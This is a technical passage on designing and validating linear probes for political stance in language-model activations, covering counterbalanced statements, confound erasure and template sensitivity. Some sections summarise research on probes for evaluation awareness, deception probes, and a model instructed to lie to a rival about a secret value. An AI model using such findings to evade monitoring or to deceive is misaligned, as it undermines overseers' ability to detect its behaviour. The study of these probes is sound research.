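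Word baselines are most useful on test items whose wording points to the wrong answer. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed four models for what a user's request requires, such as information from outside the conversation. One of their 220 misleading requests mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need for live data, but the request contains the answer. On these requests, the probes beat the best text-only classifier by 20 to 24 percentage points. This result rules out the particular clues that the misleading wording reversed as an explanation for the probes' accuracy, whereas a high score on ordinary requests could not.

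### Testing for the surface feature directly

A researcher can also train a second probe to predict the surface feature, such as the presence of "not", from the same activations. This second probe will probably succeed, but that isn't evidence against the stance probe, because activations contain a lot of information that any one probe doesn't use. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers trained models on data where a property never varied, which made it useless for the task, yet probes could still detect it.

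The scores of the stance probe and the "not" probe will be correlated across a confounded dataset whatever the stance probe detects, so the researcher should calculate the correlation separately among pro statements and among con statements. If pro statements with a higher "not" score consistently get a lower stance score, the stance probe is probably responding to "not" or to something that accompanies it, such as milder support.

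This requires the feature to vary within each stance, but the invented dataset has only 10 pro statements with "not". Texts without a stance solve this problem, as they did for tone. "The museum is open on Mondays" and "The museum is not open on Mondays" differ in polarity, but neither takes a side on rents. If the stance probe separates such pairs about as widely as it separates pro from con, it is detecting "not".

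A small gap on the museum pairs is less conclusive, because the model may represent "is not" in a factual sentence differently from "should not" in a sentence about policy. A closer match would pair "Readers should not confuse the rent cap with the rent freeze" with "Readers should distinguish the rent cap from the rent freeze". Both sentences use "should" and mention the policy, but neither supports or opposes it.

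## How do you build a dataset in which stance varies independently?

Counterbalancing can remove a confound because it makes each surface feature occur equally often with each stance. Word baselines and shuffled labels can only expose the confound. To counterbalance a dataset, the researcher chooses which features to balance and then, for each of many issues, writes a statement for every combination of those features.

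### Eight statements about rents

With two stances, two polarities and two tones, each issue needs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 statements. These are the eight for the rent cap.

| No. | Stance | Polarity | Tone | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pro | Affirmative | Warm | To help families flourish, the city should cap rents. |
| 2 | Pro | Affirmative | Grim | With families in despair, the city should cap rents. |
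| 3 | Pro | Negated | Warm | To help families flourish, the city should not leave rents to the market. |
| 4 | Pro | Negated | Grim | With families in despair, the city should not leave rents to the market. |
| 5 | Con | Affirmative | Warm | To help families flourish, the city should leave rents to the market. |
| 6 | Con | Affirmative | Grim | With families in despair, the city should leave rents to the market. |
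| 7 | Con | Negated | Warm | To help families flourish, the city should not cap rents. |
| 8 | Con | Negated | Grim | With families in despair, the city should not cap rents. |

"Cap rents", "leave rents to the market" and "not" each appear in two pro and two con statements. The two opening phrases, which set the tone, don't indicate the stance because both have four words and fit all four main clauses. Probes usually read the last token, so these phrases come first and every statement ends with the policy rather than an emotional word.

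*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related method to find a direction for declining to answer. It criticises earlier work for taking its two sets of prompts from unrelated sources, since those prompts can differ in many other ways. Instead, it has a language model cut the decisive phrase out of a prompt to make a template, then fill the gap with a phrase of the opposite kind. The rest of the prompt stays the same, but the new phrase can still differ from the old one in several ways. The rent statements avoid part of that problem by using separate slots for the tone, the word "not" and the outcome.

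No single word predicts the stance in these statements, but pairs of words do, such as "not" and "cap", which together always mean con. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) give an example with four training phrases, where "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, yet a classifier can memorise the four pairs and then misclassify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

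Balancing the combinations of "not" and outcome as well, so that each is equally common on both sides, would leave no stance to detect, because the two together determine the stance in the rent statements. Schwartz and Stanovsky make the general point that a dataset balanced for every combination of words contains nothing to learn. The practical answer, as with the cannabis statements, is to vary the wording ("limit", "freeze", "let landlords set rents").

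They also argue that balancing is undesirable, because a model should learn what words usually imply and rely on that when the context is unclear. This is a reasonable objection to balancing a language model's training data, but a weak one to balancing a probe's data, because a probe should not treat the word "not" as a sign of opposition.

### Repeating the design over issues

Forty issues give 320 statements, and three wordings of each give 960. If every proposal asks for a new law, the pro side always favors change and more government, so half the proposals could instead ask to repeal something. The pro side should also be left-wing on about half of the proposals.

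A few neutral statements, such as "The city is debating whether to cap rents", can serve as the baseline for the flip test. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) includes two opposing and two neutral statements for each of 24 policy topics.

To probe answers instead of statements, the researcher follows each statement with "Do you agree?" and records activations for both "yes" and "no", with the options listed in both orders. This makes 8 statements × 2 answers × 2 orders = 32 texts per issue, or 1,280 for forty issues. Separating the effect of an option's letter from that of its position takes all four arrangements of letters and options, which doubles the count to 64 texts per issue. Each text is labeled with the stance its answer expresses. "Yes" to statement 1 is pro and "yes" to statement 5 is con, so a tendency to say yes no longer looks like support.

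### The correlation table

Before collecting activations, the researcher should check the dataset's balance by correlating each pair of listed features. The table shows these correlations for the eight rent statements.

| | Stance | Polarity | Tone | Mentions the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity | 0 | | | |
| Tone | 0 | 0 | | |
| Mentions the cap | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Number of words | 0 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.95 |

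Only the stance column must be close to zero. Statements that mention the cap are shorter, because "cap rents" has fewer words than "leave rents to the market", but this is harmless as long as both outcomes are equally common on each side.

In a real dataset, the entries for tone should come from people who rate the finished statements, not from the writer's intended labels. It is also worth adding rows for how strongly each statement takes its side and the average probability the model gives the statement's words.

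Existing datasets often pass only part of this check. *The Geometry of Conceptors* also uses 994 of the stance tweets from Mohammad and colleagues' collection, with equal numbers for and against on each of five topics. This balance keeps topic from predicting stance, but it doesn't control for tone, which predicted stance well on three of the five topics.

### How little imbalance is enough

Let ρ be the share of pro statements that are affirmative minus the share of con statements that are affirmative. If the dataset is evenly split on both stance and polarity, ρ is also the correlation between them.

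In the invented rent-cap example, each statement sits at (s, 3n), with s and n equal to +1/2 or −1/2. The difference of means is now (1, 3ρ), and

score = s + 9ρ·n

A pro statement with "not" scores (1 − 9ρ)/2. If ρ exceeds 1/9, this score is negative and the probe classifies the statement as con. This threshold corresponds to the earlier limit of 44 percent mismatched statements on each side. A 60/40 split gives ρ = 0.2, which is already too uneven.

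Imbalances in different features add up. If tone is as strong as polarity, the score is s + 9ρ₁·n + 9ρ₂·v, where v is the tone and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the gaps for polarity and tone. The probe then gets a negated, grim pro statement wrong once ρ₁ + ρ₂ exceeds 1/9. Two gaps of 0.06 are enough, although neither would cause this error alone.

As with option order, tossing a coin for each statement does not reliably balance polarity. It would leave |ρ| above 1/9 in about 60 percent of datasets with 16 pro and 16 con statements, and in about 10 percent of those with 100 of each.

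The factor of three is invented. A researcher can estimate the real factor from balanced data by dividing the distance between the affirmative and negated averages by the distance between the pro and con averages. If this ratio is k, the threshold is 1/k².

Someone with an unbalanced dataset can discard statements until the cells are equal in size. *When More is Less* (2023) tested this on medical data by equalising how common a disease was in the records of two hospitals. Balancing often, but not always, improved accuracy for the worst-served group of patients, and it did so more consistently when the comparison held the amount of data fixed. A difference of means can be balanced without discarding statements. One can average the activations within each cell, then average the cell means on each side and subtract. In the rent-cap example, this gives the direction (1, 0) for any ρ, as long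 as no cell is empty, though a cell with only a few statements adds noise.

### Why logistic regression can do better

The difference of means uses only the two class averages, so it ignores how much activations vary within each class. That variation is informative when stance and polarity don't fully coincide. If the pro class contains both affirmative and negated statements, its activations spread widely along the polarity axis, which shows that this axis predicts stance poorly.

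Marks and Tegmark use this information in a correction to the difference of means:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ(pro) − μ(con))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how much the activations vary around their own class average in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on directions where they vary widely. This is linear discriminant analysis, and Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction given unlimited data and equal spread in both classes.

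The table shows the results of applying the correction to the rent-cap example, with random noise (standard deviation 0.5) added along both axes. Each value is the average score of a pro statement that contains "not", scaled so that stance has a weight of 1.

| Affirmative share, pro and con | ρ | Difference of means | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 55% and 45% | 0.1 | +0.05 | +0.45 |
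| 60% and 40% | 0.2 | −0.40 | +0.41 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.5 | −1.75 | +0.21 |
| 100% and 0% | 1 | −4.00 | −4.00 |

With the correction, the average score turns negative only when ρ exceeds 2/3. In the last row there are no mismatched statements, so the spread within each class is only noise and the correction makes no difference.

With real data, however, a probe with 4,096 weights trained on 320 statements can fit a handful of mismatched statements by memorising them, and will then fail on new ones. The correction also changes both the direction and the threshold, which may be a problem if the direction is for steering. The statements therefore still need to be written carefully, with logistic regression as a safeguard against the imbalance that remains.

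### Reverse-worded questions in surveys

Attitude surveys have long used a similar design. To offset acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, researchers word some items in the opposite direction and reverse their scores. Suppose someone answers 4 out of 5 (agree) to both "The city should cap rents" and "The city should leave rents to the market". Reversing the second answer gives 6 − 4 = 2, so the average is a neutral 3. Acquiescence cancels for the same reason that polarity cancels in a balanced difference of means.

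*Examining the Effect of Reverse Worded Items on the Factor Structure* distinguishes two kinds of reversed item. Negated items add a word such as "not", and polar opposite items replace a word with its opposite ("I am sad" on a happiness scale). The rent statements include both kinds.

Reversing items has known drawbacks. *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* points out that a tired person can simply confirm "I am tired" but needs more thought to reject "I am fit", and concludes that survey designers should not reverse items at all. *Confidence in mathematics is confounded by responses to reverse-coded items* cites research in which up to 53 percent of pupils in grades 3 to 5 misunderstood negatively worded items. In another study it cites, answers to negative and positive wordings of the same content agreed poorly to moderately, with coefficients between 0.35 and 0.76,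 where 1 is perfect agreement.

Reversed items can also seem to measure a separate trait. When researchers look for the fewest underlying traits that explain a set of answers, the negatively worded items often form their own group, even though the questionnaire covers a single trait. *How Does the Valence of Wording Affect Features of a Scale?* found that in a student burnout questionnaire, negative wording had a stronger effect of this kind than positive wording. According to the guidelines in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a negated item is not the exact opposite of the original, and reversed items should be used sparingly.

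A probe's dataset can't follow that last piece of advice, because a few reversed items would leave ρ far above 1/9. It also can't use only polar opposites, which have the same flaw as the "legal" and "banned" pairs. The warning about inexact opposites still applies, since a negated policy statement is often milder or less definite than the affirmative version. The separate group of negated items closely parallels the polarity-sensitive truth direction that Bürger and colleagues found when they crossed truth with polarity.

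Human raters can check whether the reversed statements take the opposite side. *Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024) uses 239 policy statements, with paraphrased, negated and opposite versions, to test whether language models answer political questions consistently. It also tests how consistent people are, by having six students mark agree or disagree on 200 items, made up of 50 of the statements and three variants of each. The set would be a good starting point for a stance dataset, but it would need added variation in tone. Raters for a probe's dataset should mark which side each statement takes as well as whether they agree with it.

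### Training on some cells and testing on others

Testing on held-out statements from all eight cells shows whether the probe works on the kinds of statement it has seen. A harder test is to leave some cells out of training and test the probe on them. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes a similar test on brain activity. Researchers trained a linear classifier to tell two contexts apart with one pair of colours, blue and green, and tested it with another, pink and khaki. It worked across the pairs once the animals had learned the task, which suggests that the neurons represented the context and not only the colours.

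Leaving out a single cell is a mistake when using a difference of means, because it creates a confound. Without cell 4, two thirds of the remaining pro statements are affirmative, compared with half of the con statements, which makes ρ 1/6.

A better split uses cells 1, 4, 6 and 7 for training and the other four for testing. In both halves, each side has two statements, one affirmative and one negated, and one of the two is warm and the other grim. In the training half, the pro statements are affirmative and warm or negated and grim, and the con statements have the other two combinations. In the test half, the pro and con combinations are swapped, so a probe that had learned the combination of polarity and tone would get every test statement wrong. This is a realistic risk, since Marks could read a similar combination of a speaker's name and "not" from LLaMA-2-13B. The researcher then swaps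 the halves and repeats the test, ideally on issues that were also absent from training.

An average over cells can hide a failure in one of them. If seven cells score 97 percent and one scores 41, the average is 90. AUROC compares pro statements with con statements, so it can't be computed within one cell, but it can be computed for each of the 16 pairs of a pro cell and a con cell. When the cells are equal in size, overall AUROC is the average of these 16 values, a special case of a formula in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026). The pair most likely to fail is cell 4 (pro, negated, grim) and cell 5 (con, affirmative, warm), because both use wording that is less typical of their stance.

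It makes sense to report accuracy for every cell and highlight the lowest. Worst-group accuracy is a common measure in machine learning. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa and Hashimoto, 2019) reports that training to minimise the worst loss over groups did not help by itself, because large networks fitted every training example in every group and still failed on new examples from some groups. Adding a stronger penalty on the weights, or stopping training early, raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. A linear probe with more weights than training statements can likewise fit them all and still fail on new ones, so its worst-cell accuracy has to be measured on new statements.

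The worst of eight cells also scores low partly by chance. If a probe's true accuracy is 90 percent in every cell and each cell has 40 test statements, the lowest cell will typically score about 83 percent. Confidence intervals for each cell keep readers from overreacting to such a score.

Kumar and colleagues turn the accuracy on mismatched items into a spuriousness score:

|1 − A/A*|

A is the classifier's accuracy on mismatched items, and A* is a clean classifier's accuracy on the same items. If A is 60 percent and A* is 90 percent, the score is 0.33. The clean classifier is trained on items that all share one value of the confound. For stance, that would mean training only on affirmative statements, and the probe could still be detecting which outcome a statement mentions, so a probe trained on all eight cells is a better reference.

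### What balancing can't fix

Some cells contain unnatural sentences. Few people who want a rent cap would say "To help families flourish, the city should not leave rents to the market", and a model may represent an odd sentence differently from an ordinary one. The row for word probability in the correlation table shows whether the odd sentences fall mostly on one side. Even if they don't, a probe trained on stilted sentences may do badly on ordinary arguments.

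Language models will probably write most of the statements, and they may make pro statements longer or hedge more when they argue against something. Templates prevent these differences but produce less varied statements than free writing does. A recent set of contrast pairs shows that careful procedure can at least partly control the differences in free writing.

The set, Rosetta Concept Pairs, covers 17 concepts such as urgency, sentiment and negation, but none of them is a stance on a policy. According to *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), 14 models from five companies wrote pairs of passages of about 150 to 350 tokens. One passage expresses the concept, and the other has the same topic and formality but lacks the concept. A pair stayed in the set only if every model that contributed to it agreed on the label.

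Thirty-one people checked a sample of the pairs. For each of 14 concepts, at least 76 percent of ratings judged the pairs valid, but for moral valence only 45 percent did. Passages that should have been morally neutral were morally bad, so the pairs contrasted good with bad instead of moral with neutral. Henry notes that a probe separates such pairs perfectly, which is why only human raters could find the error.

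A second error reversed about 72 percent of the labels on the pairs about exfiltration (smuggling data out), until Henry corrected them. Reversing a random share f of the labels multiplies the expected difference of means by 1 − 2f, which here is −0.44. The probe still finds the right axis but points the wrong way along it, so an opinion probe with this error would classify supporters as opponents and opponents as supporters.

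Matching topic and formality removes two important confounds. But the design doesn't cross the concepts with each other, so the urgent passages may contain more negation or grimmer words than their partners. The rule about unanimous labels may even favour pairs with obvious cues, because those are the easiest to agree on. Leaving out each of the 14 models in turn did not change the main results, so they probably don't depend on one model's style. They could still depend on habits that all 14 share, and Henry has not yet run the planned comparison with pairs written by people.

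A stable direction also doesn't show that the pairs are free of confounds. Henry split each concept's pairs in half and computed a direction from each half. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 across seven models, but a confound present in both halves would produce the same agreement.

The general weakness of balancing is that it controls only for the features a researcher has noticed. Reading the statements that the probe gets most badly wrong is a good way to find others. Each new candidate gets a row in the correlation table, and if it correlates with stance, some statements need rewriting.

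### Erasing the confound afterwards

A researcher can try to remove the confound from the activations instead of rewriting the statements. In null-space projection, for example, the researcher trains a probe for the confound, removes that probe's direction from every activation, and repeats until no probe can detect the confound.

Kumar and colleagues show that removing negation by projection can also destroy the feature the researcher wanted to keep. A probe for "not" puts some weight on stance when the two are correlated, so removing its direction removes some of the stance as well. They started with a classifier that detected contradictions between sentences without using negation words. Removing negation should not have harmed it, but its accuracy eventually fell to chance at every nonzero correlation they tried between negation and contradiction. Accuracy stayed high only when the two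 were uncorrelated.

Stopping early didn't solve the problem, since in an artificial dataset the classifier relied more on the unwanted feature after some rounds of projection than it had at the start. These results also suggest that if an opinion probe's accuracy drops after a researcher projects out "not", this doesn't prove that the probe was using it.

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that needs no probe for the confound. It rests on a theorem that a linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, under any of the usual (convex) loss functions, exactly when the groups' average activations differ. The method therefore makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the direction that separates the groups, and reverses the rescaling.

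The rent-cap example shows how this compares with balancing. When ρ is positive, more of the affirmative statements are pro, so the affirmative and negated averages differ by (ρ, 3) and not by (0, 3). Erasing that direction and fitting a difference of means to what remains gives

score ∝ s − ρ·n

At ρ = 0.2, erasure changes the weight on polarity from 1.8 to −0.2, so the probe now classifies every mismatched statement correctly. But if every con statement contains "not" and no pro statement does, ρ is 1 and s equals n throughout the training data. Erasing "not" then also erases the stance, so the score is always zero.

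The leftover −ρ·n is unavoidable. He and colleagues prove that when a task and a confound are correlated, no linear score can separate the task's classes and also have the same average for both groups of the confound, both overall and within each class. In the rent example, if "not" made no difference to the score among pro statements or among con statements, affirmative statements would still score higher on average, because more of them are pro. To make the overall averages equal, the probe has to score statements with "not" higher within each side.

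They demonstrate this on chest X-rays, where the task is to detect a collapsed lung and the confound is a chest tube. About 88 percent of images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of the rest. After LEACE, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) presents a variant that preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label, but He and colleagues show that it can't avoid the conflict either.

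Their own solution equalises the averages within each diagnosis, which recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE. For rents, this means removing the difference between affirmative and negated statements within the pro side and within the con side. That difference is (0, 3), and removing it reduces the score to s, as with balanced data. But the method needs statements in all four combinations of stance and polarity, so erasure can't replace mismatched statements that are missing altogether. It is most useful for text that nobody can rewrite, such as tweets.

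Checking that erasure worked also takes new data. A newly trained linear probe for "not" will always score at chance on the activations used to fit LEACE, so testing on them can't show that erasure worked. On new statements, some of the difference usually remains, and He and colleagues show that the error grows with the ratio of activation entries to examples. With 4,096 entries and 320 statements, the error could be large.

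## Does the direction survive new wording and a new context?

The eight rent statements share one template: an opening phrase, then "the city should" and a policy. A direction fitted on them may work only for sentences built that way, even if stance, polarity and tone are balanced. Template words that are the same on both sides cancel in the subtraction, but the template can also affect how the model represents the difference between pro and con. The direction from template j is then

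w_j = S + R_j

where S is the pro-con difference common to all templates and R_j is the part that depends on template j. New statements in the same template contain R_j too, so a good score on them doesn't show how large S is. The problem is worse when the template words themselves differ between the sides ("I gladly support the proposal that" and "I have to object to the proposal that").

### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

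The most thorough experiment on this problem concerns probes for whether a model is aware of being tested, not probes for opinion. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, uses the standard difference of means between prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that describe ordinary use. The method doesn't specify how to word these prompts, so Noël wrote six framings of each kind and combined them into 36 pairs, with identical task text in every pair.

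For any one framing pair, directions from two separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different framing pairs had an average cosine of only 0.37 (0.35 using only the last token). This average includes framing pairs that share one framing. Noël attributes 27 percent of the variance in the directions to what all 36 share, which implies a cosine of about 0.27 between two directions with no framing in common.

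The 0.9995 agreement between halves of the dataset may only reflect how repetitive the dataset is. The same framing text surrounded every task, so a single task was enough to give nearly the same direction. In another researcher's prompts, whose wording varied from item to item, the direction from one item had a cosine of only 0.14 with the direction from the full set.

Noël then tested how well each direction separated 400 other prompts, labelled as testing or real use. The score is the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 across layers. The table shows scores for three framing pairs on four sizes of Qwen2.5. All three pairs use the same evaluation framing, a trial monitored by an oversight team.

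| Framing for ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent midway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Production service answering an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who picked the first framing would report that larger models are more aware of being tested, while one who picked the last would report the opposite. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) and Manek (2026) had already reported trends in opposite directions.

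A correlation over four models is fragile, and the −0.82 depends almost entirely on the smallest model. Noël responds that trends computed from separate halves of the test prompts had a correlation of 0.87 after adjusting for the smaller samples. This rules out chance in the choice of test prompts, but it doesn't show that four other models of the same sizes would produce the same trends.

### Why more items don't help

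Noël also divided the variance in the scores among its sources. Only 0.8 percent came from consistent differences between models. Much more came from the interaction between model and wording, meaning that the ranking of the models changes with the wording. In the table, the 0.5B model has the lowest score in the first row and the highest in the last.

The reliability of a ranking of models is

reliability = V_m / (V_m + V_mw/k + V_mi/n + V_r/(k·n))

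Here V_m is the variance between models, V_mw the interaction of model and wording, V_mi the interaction of model and test items, and V_r the remainder. The ranking uses k wordings and n sets of items. A reliability of 1 means that new wordings and items would give the same ranking.

With one wording, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, because the number of items, n, doesn't affect V_mw/k. Unlimited wordings with the original items would raise it to 0.541. Noël estimates that about nine wordings would be enough to reach the conventional standard of 0.80 if models differed as much as published scores suggest. With the smaller differences measured, no number of wordings would reach 0.80 without more items.

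The 0.8 percent comes from four models in one family. When Noël repeated the analysis on two other families, one with models of up to 32 billion parameters, the models' share was 3.2 percent for Qwen3 and 13.1 percent for OLMo-2. In both families, the interaction with wording was still larger than the differences between models.

The framings were also deliberately chosen, and a narrower set would have produced smaller differences. Noël replies that the correlations in both earlier papers fall within the range of the 36 pairs. This is weak support because that range, −0.99 to +0.94, covers nearly every possible correlation. The framings differ in content as well as wording. One mentions privacy and another mentions a user waiting for results, so part of the disagreement between directions comes from content that a researcher could have kept constant.

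*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) provides independent evidence that wording matters this much. It compares 2,000 deception probes and finds that the design of the system prompt explains 70.6 percent of the variance in their performance, more than the training data or the layer does.

### A direction with no content

A direction can also get a good score without containing any information about the concept. Noël took the pair differences behind Manek's published directions and reversed a random selection of them before averaging:

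d = (1/n) Σ ±(a_i − b_i)

where a_i and b_i are the two activations of pair i and the sign is random for each pair. This removes whatever the pairs consistently had in common. The average score of such directions was still between 70 and 116 percent of the published score, in eight comparisons covering four models and two prompt formats. In two of the eight, it was higher than the published score.

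The test set explains much of this. A classifier that only counted words separated its two halves with an AUROC of 0.993, because one half consisted of multiple-choice questions and the other of real user requests. When the halves differ that much, many directions separate them to some degree. The scoring rule then picks the best layer and counts a reversed ranking as a success.

This control complements selectivity and the permutation test by keeping the real test labels and randomising only the direction. It measures how much of a score comes from the test set and the scoring rule. An opinion probe tested on left-wing posts from one website and right-wing posts from another could score well because the websites differ.

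### Several templates for an opinion probe

Noël's framings differ between the two sides of each contrast. There is evidence that a template matters even when it is the same on both sides, though it should matter less. Poulis and colleagues fitted truth directions on the same statements with and without a preceding question such as "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two directions were nearly perpendicular. But directions fitted with differently worded questions agreed closely with each other. The result held when both prompts ended in a full stop, so the last token doesn't explain it.

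What the model has to do with a statement may therefore matter more than the exact words around it. A set of templates for opinion should include different tasks as well as paraphrases, such as a bare statement, a letter to a newspaper and an answer to a question. Each template should contain the same balanced statements. The researcher then fits one direction per template and tests it on every template, using issues left out of training. These AUROCs are invented:

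| Trained on | Bare statement | Letter | Answer to a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Letter | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Answer to a question | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.98 |

The first two templates share a direction that the third does not. The results should include the full table, because the overall average of 0.79 would hide this difference. They should also report scores below 0.5 without flipping them, because a probe that mistakes supporters for opponents has not succeeded.

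The cosines between directions are useful too, as long as the researcher compares them with the cosine between two halves of the same template. They also give an idea of how many templates to combine. Suppose that the R_j are perpendicular to S and to each other, and that all have the same length. If two templates' directions have a cosine of c, the average of k such directions has a cosine with S of

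√(k·c / (1 + (k − 1)·c))

If the directions from any two templates have a cosine similarity c of 0.27, the cosine similarity with S, the component all the templates share, is 0.52 for one template's direction and 0.88 for the average of nine. But S includes any confound that the templates share.

Studies of opinion probes can also adopt two more practices from Noël's experiment. One is to report, for each template, the scores of directions computed from randomly reversed pairs, using the same rule for choosing the layer. The other is to publish details such as which tokens are averaged and how the prompt encodes line breaks. Across 12 versions of the code that all fitted the same published description, such choices accounted for 27.5 percent of the variance, more than any other single source.

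Varying the format in training can also improve a probe. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) finds that probes for evaluation awareness mostly detect the format of benchmark questions and fail on free-form prompts. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), training on pairs in which format and context varied independently recovered a real signal for context.

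For opinion, the closest evidence comes from models' answers. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) compares fill-in-the-blank prompts with prompts written by a language model. On neutral questions, answers to the fill-in-the-blank prompts were 0.48 scale points from neutral on average, compared with 0.07 for the model-written prompts. The fill-in-the-blank prompts pushed answers toward the words that filled the blank, and a researcher could mistake this shift for the model's own leaning.

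### The same statement after different text

The text before a statement can change the statement's activation even if its wording stays the same. In an early experiment in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) put a premise such as "Four children are playing in some water" before a claim such as "The children are wet". Truth probes responded to the premise, as they should. But in Llama2-7b, probes trained without premises often responded about as strongly to an unrelated or scrambled premise as to a relevant one. Training with premises reduced the effect of irrelevant premises to roughly 40 to 80 percent of that of relevant ones.

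Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far context turns the truth direction. In four models, the directions with and without context were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closest in the middle layers, but they never coincided. Any added text will change activations somewhat, so the comparison with random text is more informative. On political claims, a relevant fact-check turned the direction 12 to 21 degrees more than random text did in the final layer of the two larger models, while the two smaller ones showed no significant difference. Text that contradicted what a model had learned in training turned the direction more than text that agreed with it.

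A conversation can completely reverse the direction's classifications. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, 2026) fitted a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B on general yes-or-no questions. The training data included prompts telling the model it was "opposite day", so that the direction would not simply track the answer the model was about to give. They then replayed conversations in which a model claims to be conscious or describes the spiritual power of chakras.

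As the conversations went on, the direction still separated right from wrong answers to general questions, but it came to rank wrong answers above right ones on questions about the subject of the conversation. The accuracy of the model's own answers also fell, from 78 percent to zero on questions about chakras but only from 99 to 95 percent on general facts.

In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth with the side being argued. Science fiction stories on similar subjects had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest the representations follow the role the model is playing. They tested only a few conversations, and the 4B version of the model showed little change.

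The effect of steering can also reverse. A direction that normally pushed the model towards "yes" pushed it towards "no" after the chakra conversation, though not after the conversation about consciousness.

Models' stated opinions also change during a conversation. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) samples 300 five-turn conversations with ten models and finds that the model took the same position in the first and last turns in only 31.5 percent of them. A probe score from the start of a conversation may therefore no longer apply a few turns later.

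### Has the probe failed, or has the model changed?

Whether a probe's output should stay the same in a new context depends on whose stance the probe is meant to detect. Irony aside, "The city should cap rents" supports a cap whatever conversation comes before it, so a probe for the text's stance is wrong if its output reverses. For a probe of the model's own view, a reversal could be correct, because the conversation may have changed which side the model favours.

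Retraining the probe can also change its scores. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gave Llama-3.1-8B a secret value, 0 or 1, and told it to report the value truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained probes for the true value on conversations with allies and tested them on conversations with rivals, under 14 wordings of the instructions. Probes retrained for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe trained once under another wording stayed between 0.875 and 1.000.

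Under one wording, both probes were perfect on allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on rivals. Both read the same activations, and the second probe could still read the true value from them, so the first probe's low score can't mean that the value was missing. The true value and the answer the instructions call for are always the same with allies, so a probe can learn either, but they are opposites with rivals.

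*Representations in Motion* (2026) fits one factuality direction under an honest system prompt and another under a lying one, and reports that the two rotate apart across the layers. This rotation may partly reflect what each probe happened to learn.

Leaving the probe unchanged isn't always better. When the model had to work out the secret value from a comparison of two numbers, a probe from the original game scored as low as 0.282, while newly trained ones reached 1.000. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting both. For a probe of the text's stance, the combinations suggest different explanations:

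| Original probe in the new context | Newly trained probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The original direction carries over |
| Works | Fails | The new probe learned something else |
| Fails on every issue | Works | Stance is still readable, but along another direction |
| Reverses only on the issue discussed | Works | The model represents statements on that issue differently |
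| Fails | Fails | Stance may no longer be linearly readable at that layer |

The test needs statements on unrelated issues, like Lampinen and colleagues' general questions, to distinguish the third row from the fourth. The new probe also needs testing on mismatched items.

A useful test of whether a probe tracks the model's own view is to have the model argue for the rent cap, then against it, then for it again. If the score changes sign each time the model switches sides, the probe is tracking the side being argued rather than a lasting view. This won't necessarily happen in every setting. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that prompting a model to play a historical figure changed its answers but barely changed its truth representations.

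## How do published political-opinion probes stand up, and whose opinion do they read?

Most published political probes train on material other than pro and con statements. Hu and colleagues pair a left-leaning comment with a right-leaning one on each headline. The other main studies use politicians' names, tweets, or separate collections of liberal and conservative texts. A probe can learn different shortcuts from these materials than from badly built pairs.

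### A prompt in which only the name changes

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) wrote 552 prompts, one for each member of the 2019 to 2021 US Congress and one for the president. Each prompt asks for a statement by the politician and ends with "In 2019, [NAME] said that". They therefore recorded the activations before the model had written any of the statement.

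The labels are DW-NOMINATE scores, which political scientists calculate from lawmakers' votes. The scores run from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Kim and colleagues fitted a linear probe to each attention head, a component within a layer that moves information between tokens. Llama-2-7b-chat has 1,024 attention heads. They trained the probes on half of the politicians, tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves.

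In each of three models, the best head's predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores. With shuffled labels, the best head's correlation was about 0.15. This is probably above zero because it was picked as the highest, and the highest of 1,024 chance correlations would be roughly 0.14. More flexible probes did no better than linear ones.

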